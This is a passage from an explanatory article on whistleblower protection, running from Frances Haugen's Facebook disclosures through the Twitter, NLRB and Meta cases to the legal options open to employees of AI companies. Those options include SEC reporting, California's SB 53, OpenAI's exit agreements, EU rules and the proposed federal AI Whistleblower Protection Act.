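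The approach was not entirely new, although Angwin called it novel. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, told Whistleblower Network News that his firm had filed many securities complaints against Facebook since 2017. He said the people behind those complaints had stayed anonymous, whereas Haugen was willing to appear in public.

### Congress and the press

Haugen had copied the documents before she left Facebook. The office hired lawyers, media coaches and a public relations firm, and assembled a team to redact the papers before they went to Congress. She also gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles based on them in September 2021. In early October she revealed her identity on the television program *60 Minutes* and testified to a Senate subcommittee. Later that month a group of news organisations published more, using the redacted copies her lawyers had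 given Congress.

Haugen's reports to the SEC and Congress had the firmest protection. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Tye said that Haugen's agreement with Facebook acknowledged her right to make such reports. These protections did not necessarily cover every document she had taken. Courts tend to ask whether an employee copied only what a report needed, which could be hard to show for tens of thousands of pages.

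Haugen had much less protection for giving documents to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California, where Facebook is based, held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees who disclose information to the press. Facebook's papers were confidential but not classified, so she was not leaking in Tye's sense and did not face the prison sentence he had feared in 2014. Her main danger was a lawsuit, and Tye worried that even a frivolous one could be "very costly and devastating". Facebook had taken no legal action against her when he spoke to The Markup in October 2021.

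Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former Facebook employee, shows what can happen to someone who goes directly to the public. She published a memoir in 2025, and Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, obtained an order that stopped her from promoting it because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. She could still testify to the Senate, but the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote in a letter to Meta that the company sought $50,000 for each disparaging statement (Grassley, 2025). Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that she was still under the order in December 2026.

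### What Haugen's disclosures led to

No SEC enforcement action on Haugen's complaints has become public. In February 2022 Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints for her, alleging that Facebook had misrepresented its work against misinformation (Popovich, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*). It also filed complaints for Joohn Choe, a Facebook contractor who alleged that the company had violated US sanctions by allowing pro-Russian rebels to use the platform. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated Haugen's allegations and closed the matter. In April 2025 Grassley asked Meta how many SEC investigations it had faced. The company had not fully answered by July 2026, according to his second letter (Grassley, 2026).

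The SEC also has fewer people to pursue an unusual case. Its workforce shrank by about 15 per cent between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*.

Haugen had more effect on legislators and state governments. AIWI says her evidence contributed to the European Union's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Both were already in draft when she came forward, so she may have influenced their contents but did not start them. In the United States, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in early 2022 and passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it never reached the House floor that session. Richard Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, said "Nothing has changed" at a hearing in September 2025, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*.

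State attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, weeks after Haugen's testimony, and referred to the press reports about Facebook's internal research. They later sued under consumer protection and children's privacy laws. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026). The settlement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Hughes (2026) reported that Haugen called the settlement a great starting point for regulating social media.

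The states had years to gather their own evidence, so Haugen deserves only part of the credit. Still, the timing suggests that publication did more than the SEC complaints. The newspaper disclosures, for which she had the least legal protection, reached the attorneys general first.

Haugen's disclosure may also have made it harder for others to bring similar complaints. Six weeks after she disclosed the documents, Meta allegedly changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children, politics and harassment (Silberling, 2025, *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). A complaint like Haugen's needs an internal document that contradicts a public statement, and a company that stops doing the research may not have one.

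### Zatko and Berulis

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", had been Twitter's head of security. In 2022 Whistleblower Aid and the law firm Katz Banks Kumin sent his disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and committees of Congress. He alleged that Twitter's leaders had misled regulators and the company's board about serious weaknesses in security and privacy. These allegations suited the SEC better than Haugen's complaints did, because poor security is a familiar business risk. Tye told CNN, in remarks that Skadden Fellowships reproduced, that Zatko hadn't known about the reward program when he decided to come forward.

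Elon Musk, who was trying to withdraw from an agreement to buy Twitter, was the first to use the allegations. Fortune reported within a week that he wanted to add them to his lawsuit. A Delaware judge allowed this, but he completed the purchase in October 2022 at the original price, and the court never ruled on whether Zatko was right. Zatko had testified to the Senate in September 2022. No regulator has publicly announced a penalty against Twitter based on his disclosures.

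Whistleblower Aid returned to government cases with Daniel Berulis, who worked in information technology at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 he reported to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives federal employees' disclosures, that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, might have removed sensitive labour data. AIWI's entry adds that Russian actors seem to have gained immediate access to the information. This goes further than Berulis's own account, in which the system blocked login attempts made from a Russian Internet address with a new DOGE account.

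The board denied that a breach had occurred. Berulis said he had faced physical intimidation. AIWI lists the case as ongoing. The SEC was not involved because a government agency has no investors to mislead.

### The Meta researchers

On 14 May 2025, six current and former Meta employees gave Congress a disclosure about child safety, with documents from their work. They alleged that the company suppressed research into the dangers of its products, including virtual reality headsets, and avoided collecting evidence that children under 13 were using them. In a 2023 exchange, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher not to gather such data "due to regulatory concerns". Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Meta replied that a few examples had been combined into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues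 in its virtual and augmented reality division since 2022.

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, identified in their declarations as "Charlie" and "Delta", stayed anonymous and kept their jobs at Meta. In January 2026 Meta told DeFriez it was dismissing him, and in May it dismissed Sevedge. Whistleblower Aid and Katz Banks Kumin described both dismissals as retaliation in a letter that Grassley attached to his own. DeFriez had shared a newspaper article about the disclosures on an internal forum. Human resources deleted the post, and his manager told him that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months. Meta said it had eliminated his job in a reorganisation, although he believed nobody else on his team had been laid off.

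The lawyers have no direct proof that Meta knew who the two men were, but they suggest several ways it could have found out. The committee published the declarations, which described details of the men's jobs and the concerns they had raised. Meta records which employees open which files, and at least one document sent to the committee carried a watermark unique to the person who had opened it. SecureDrop can hide a client's contact with a lawyer but cannot remove records the employer already has.

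*Digital Realty* may also make it harder for them to sue. In the letter, their lawyers describe a disclosure to Congress but mention none to the SEC. If the men did not report to the SEC before Meta dismissed them, they cannot sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to Congress, but only about fraud and securities violations, so they would have to connect child safety to one of those. Grassley gave Meta until 5 August 2026 to respond to questions about the dismissals.

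### Who pays

Whistleblower Aid has to spend money on a case before it can tell donors that the case exists. By the time donors read about a case in the news, Tye said, "all the work has been done". In October 2021, he said the organization had spent well over $250,000 on Haugen's case, most of it before the public knew there was a Facebook whistleblower. The organization launched a public appeal, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, while she was still anonymous.

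In 2024 Whistleblower Aid spent $2.14 million and took in $1.36 million. A nonprofit can draw on earlier grants to cover a shortfall, so one such year does not mean it is failing, but it could not run a deficit of that size for long. A share of SEC rewards could fill the gap, but only if the SEC acts, and its awards usually come years after the work.

Its reliance on donors has also exposed it to criticism. In October 2021 Politico reported that Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies, had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* reported that his philanthropic organisation, Luminate, was handling Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. Greenwald's *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal* called Omidyar the main funder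 of her legal and publicity network, and argued that the campaign aimed to give governments and oligarchs control over free discussion on the Internet.

Luminate was open about its role, saying in a blog post that it would support efforts to enable "a broad public debate" about Haugen's evidence. The post is quoted in motoring.co.za's *Meet the tech billionaire and organisation behind Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen*. Omidyar cannot have given the $150,000 for Haugen's case, because she did not contact Tye until the following spring. By Tye's figures, the money would not have covered her costs either. Greenwald's point about Luminate's work in Europe is stronger, because Luminate had its own views on regulating technology companies and was helping to arrange Haugen's meetings there with the people who would write the rules.

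## What the model offers people inside AI companies

Current and former employees and contractors of companies that develop advanced AI can already use much of what Whistleblower Aid gave Haugen, the former Facebook product manager, including lawyers, encrypted contact and help with congressional hearings. But American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI insiders involve no violation.

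### What insiders already have

Tye's method starts with consulting a lawyer. AIWI lists Whistleblower Aid in its directory for AI insiders, and advises people to make contact before they take risky steps alone. The office's lawyers are licensed in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut, but not in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. A client suing under California law would therefore probably need a second lawyer from the office's network.

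An insider may also need technical advice, because a lawyer cannot easily judge whether a test result is alarming. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIWI also offers grants to AI whistleblowers.

Talking to a lawyer is fairly safe for an insider who suspects a violation of law. Disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even prosecution. But as LawAI explained in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation.

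Several officials will listen to employees of AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, testified to the Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were rushing to build advanced AI without knowing how to make it safe. *SB 53*, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Employees can also make contact securely, but as the Meta researchers' lawyers explained, an employer can often check who opened a file.

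### When the company has misled investors

Haugen's route suits an employee whose company has made false statements to investors about safety. Statements about safety now appear in securities filings, including the S-1, the registration document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. In an amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

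Suppose a different lab states in its S-1 that its newest model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and an employee has test results showing that it can. She can take the results to a lawyer in confidence, because she suspects a violation of securities law. The lawyer compares the statement with the results and explains that investors would care because a disaster could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The company would struggle to argue that its safety record is immaterial after describing it in a document written for investors. The SEC would also have less to prove than in Haugen's case, because it can bring some charges for negligence when a company is selling securities, without showing that the company knew its statement was false.

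She has good reason to file with the SEC before she complains to a manager. Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley may not cover her yet, because a company that has filed an S-1 but not completed the process may not count as listed. She could also go to California's attorney general, since SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

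Her case depends on how directly the results contradict the statement. A prediction about future models is harder to prove false than a claim about a test the company has already run, and the company could reply that she had misread an ambiguous result.

The SEC may also do nothing. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Debevoise, the SEC awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in fiscal year 2025, far less than in earlier years, and by March 2026 it had brought just one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman. But AI remains one of the SEC's stated priorities, and Debevoise warned that the time limit for fraud charges would outlast the present administration.

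### When nobody has lied or broken a law

Now suppose an employee thinks her company is planning a system it will be unable to control. The company has told investors about this risk and followed its own safety policy, and no statute forbids the project.

She has nothing to report to the SEC. If she gives technical details to an official, the trade-secrets immunity probably won't cover her, because she doesn't suspect a violation. California's main whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report violations of any federal, state or local law to the government or within the company, but not those who report a danger that is legal.

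Whistleblower Aid would probably turn her away as well. According to AIWI's directory, it accepts cases with "No clear law-breaking but with significant public interest" but not cases where nobody suspects law-breaking. A client and her lawyer must therefore have some reason to think there was a violation, even if they aren't sure.

The lawyer would therefore look for a violation that she had missed. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes this search more promising because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that skips a test it promised to run may now be breaking the law.

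If the company has kept its promises, an employee can raise the matter internally, talk to congressional staff at her own risk, resign, or speak publicly in general terms. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies spoke publicly in this way in July 2026. They signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Chief executives signed it too, so signing was fairly safe. A warning about one company's unreleased system is riskier, because the details that would make it convincing are usually confidential. Tye had the same problem when he could offer only a hypothetical e-mail.

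### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's staff ran into these limits in 2024. For years the company had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that barred them from ever criticising it, even using public facts, or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

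Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He remained free to criticise OpenAI but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

Kokotajlo described his choice in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, and six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provisions on equity. Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard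 exit agreements and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. OpenAI did all this within weeks because of the publicity, without a ruling from any regulator or court.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox article and later represented without charge the group behind an open letter. Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

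The signatories asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. That request goes further than Tye's method, which keeps protected information out of public view even when officials do not act on it.

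In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC through lawyers. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke the SEC's rule against obstructing people who want to report to it, so the SEC did not need to judge how dangerous AI was. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC has not announced any action, and Debevoise reported in 2026 that the agency had put less emphasis on enforcing the rule.

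The episode changed company policies. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. OpenAI published a policy that lets staff report to government agencies, though AIWI warned that the policy's promises against retaliation might not be legally binding.

A policy of this kind cannot establish why a company dismissed a particular person. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this. Sayidali and colleagues see the dismissal as part of a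 pattern, but the public facts don't show which account is right.

Under another California law, SB 497, a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer must then rebut that presumption. But objecting to a risky product does not necessarily count as a protected report.

### State and European law

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
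|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any law | Government, or within the company |
| California SB 53 | Employees of advanced AI developers who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or within the company |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities, or within the company; the public in limited cases |
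| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Federal officials, Congress, or within the company |

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even if it breaks no other law. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also arise in certain ways, such as through biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. When LawAI criticised an earlier draft, it gave the example of a model that could guide terrorist attacks using conventional explosives. An employee who reported such a model would probably still lack protection under the final law.

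LawAI described that draft of SB 53 as covering employees and contractors in general, but the final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. An engineer who trains a model might notice a danger first and have no protection under the law for reporting it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

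Employees in some other states have broader protection. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception. Illinois is another exception, since LawAI notes that its statute protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A researcher who reports such a danger in Chicago may therefore have a stronger claim than one who does so in San Francisco.

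In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act. The EU's AI Office also has a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a plan that is legal in California might break European law. The EU rules also protect people who go public in some circumstances, for instance if officials have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An American working for an American company might find these protections hard to enforce in the United States.

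### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to that committee in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no further action, and only one of the health and labour committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

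The bill would protect people who tell federal officials, Congress or their managers about AI-related violations of federal law, "substantial and specific" dangers to the public, or security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's technology. An employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. She could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights.

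This would close much of the gap in the second hypothetical case, but perhaps not all of it. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect it would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee who fears a system her company has only planned may struggle to show that the danger is specific.

Most of the published criticism comes from supporters who want a stronger bill. Gitau and colleagues object above all to a phrase that limits protection to reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The employee might have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and the company could point to almost any measure it had taken as a defence. They also want the bill to cover:

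- violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53;
- outside evaluators, who test a company's models but do not work for it;
- equity, which makes up about half of some engineers' pay at Anthropic;
- visas, because an employee who loses her job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

The gap for evaluators may soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Unless Congress changes the definition, the bill would not clearly protect these auditors from retaliation by developers.

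Other bills differ on whether to protect whistleblowers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released in June 2026, contained a section against retaliation. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew from it in July, dropped that section. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, called this odd because the bill created a channel for employees to report incidents but left them open to dismissal for using it.

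In October 2026, Trahan and two other House members introduced a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission polices deception of consumers, so the bill could help people who report that an AI company misled its users rather than its investors. It would also cover people who had already left the company, as Haugen had.

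### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have serious reasons to keep some information secret. LawAI warned that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's model or methods by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

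These are good arguments against publishing a model or instructions for misusing it, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. The federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or campaign groups, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. LawAI also recommends a designated government office that can handle such material securely. Trade secrets justify OpenAI's old agreements even less, since those agreements stopped people from using already public facts to criticise the company.

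Authorised recipients may do nothing, however, so Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Their exception would help the employee in the second case if officials ignored her. But a court would have to decide afterwards whether she had been right to think the danger urgent, so she would have to go public without knowing whether the law protected her.

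### Classified AI work

Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from their proposed exception. Tye's experience in 2014 is therefore a better guide than Haugen's for AI insiders working on secret government projects. They would have to follow the steps Tye took, from finding a lawyer who understands classification to submitting any article for prepublication review. An ordinary report to the SEC would be unsafe if it contained classified information.

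An AI company depends on the government for the contract, so an official who dislikes an employee's report could press the company to dismiss her, a further problem that Tye did not have. Federal law protects many contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, but the general statute leaves out work for intelligence agencies. Separate rules protect those employees, but leave enforcement to the president rather than the courts.

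The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* would extend protection to cases in which a federal employee orders the reprisal. The U.S. House scheduled the bill for consideration on 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.
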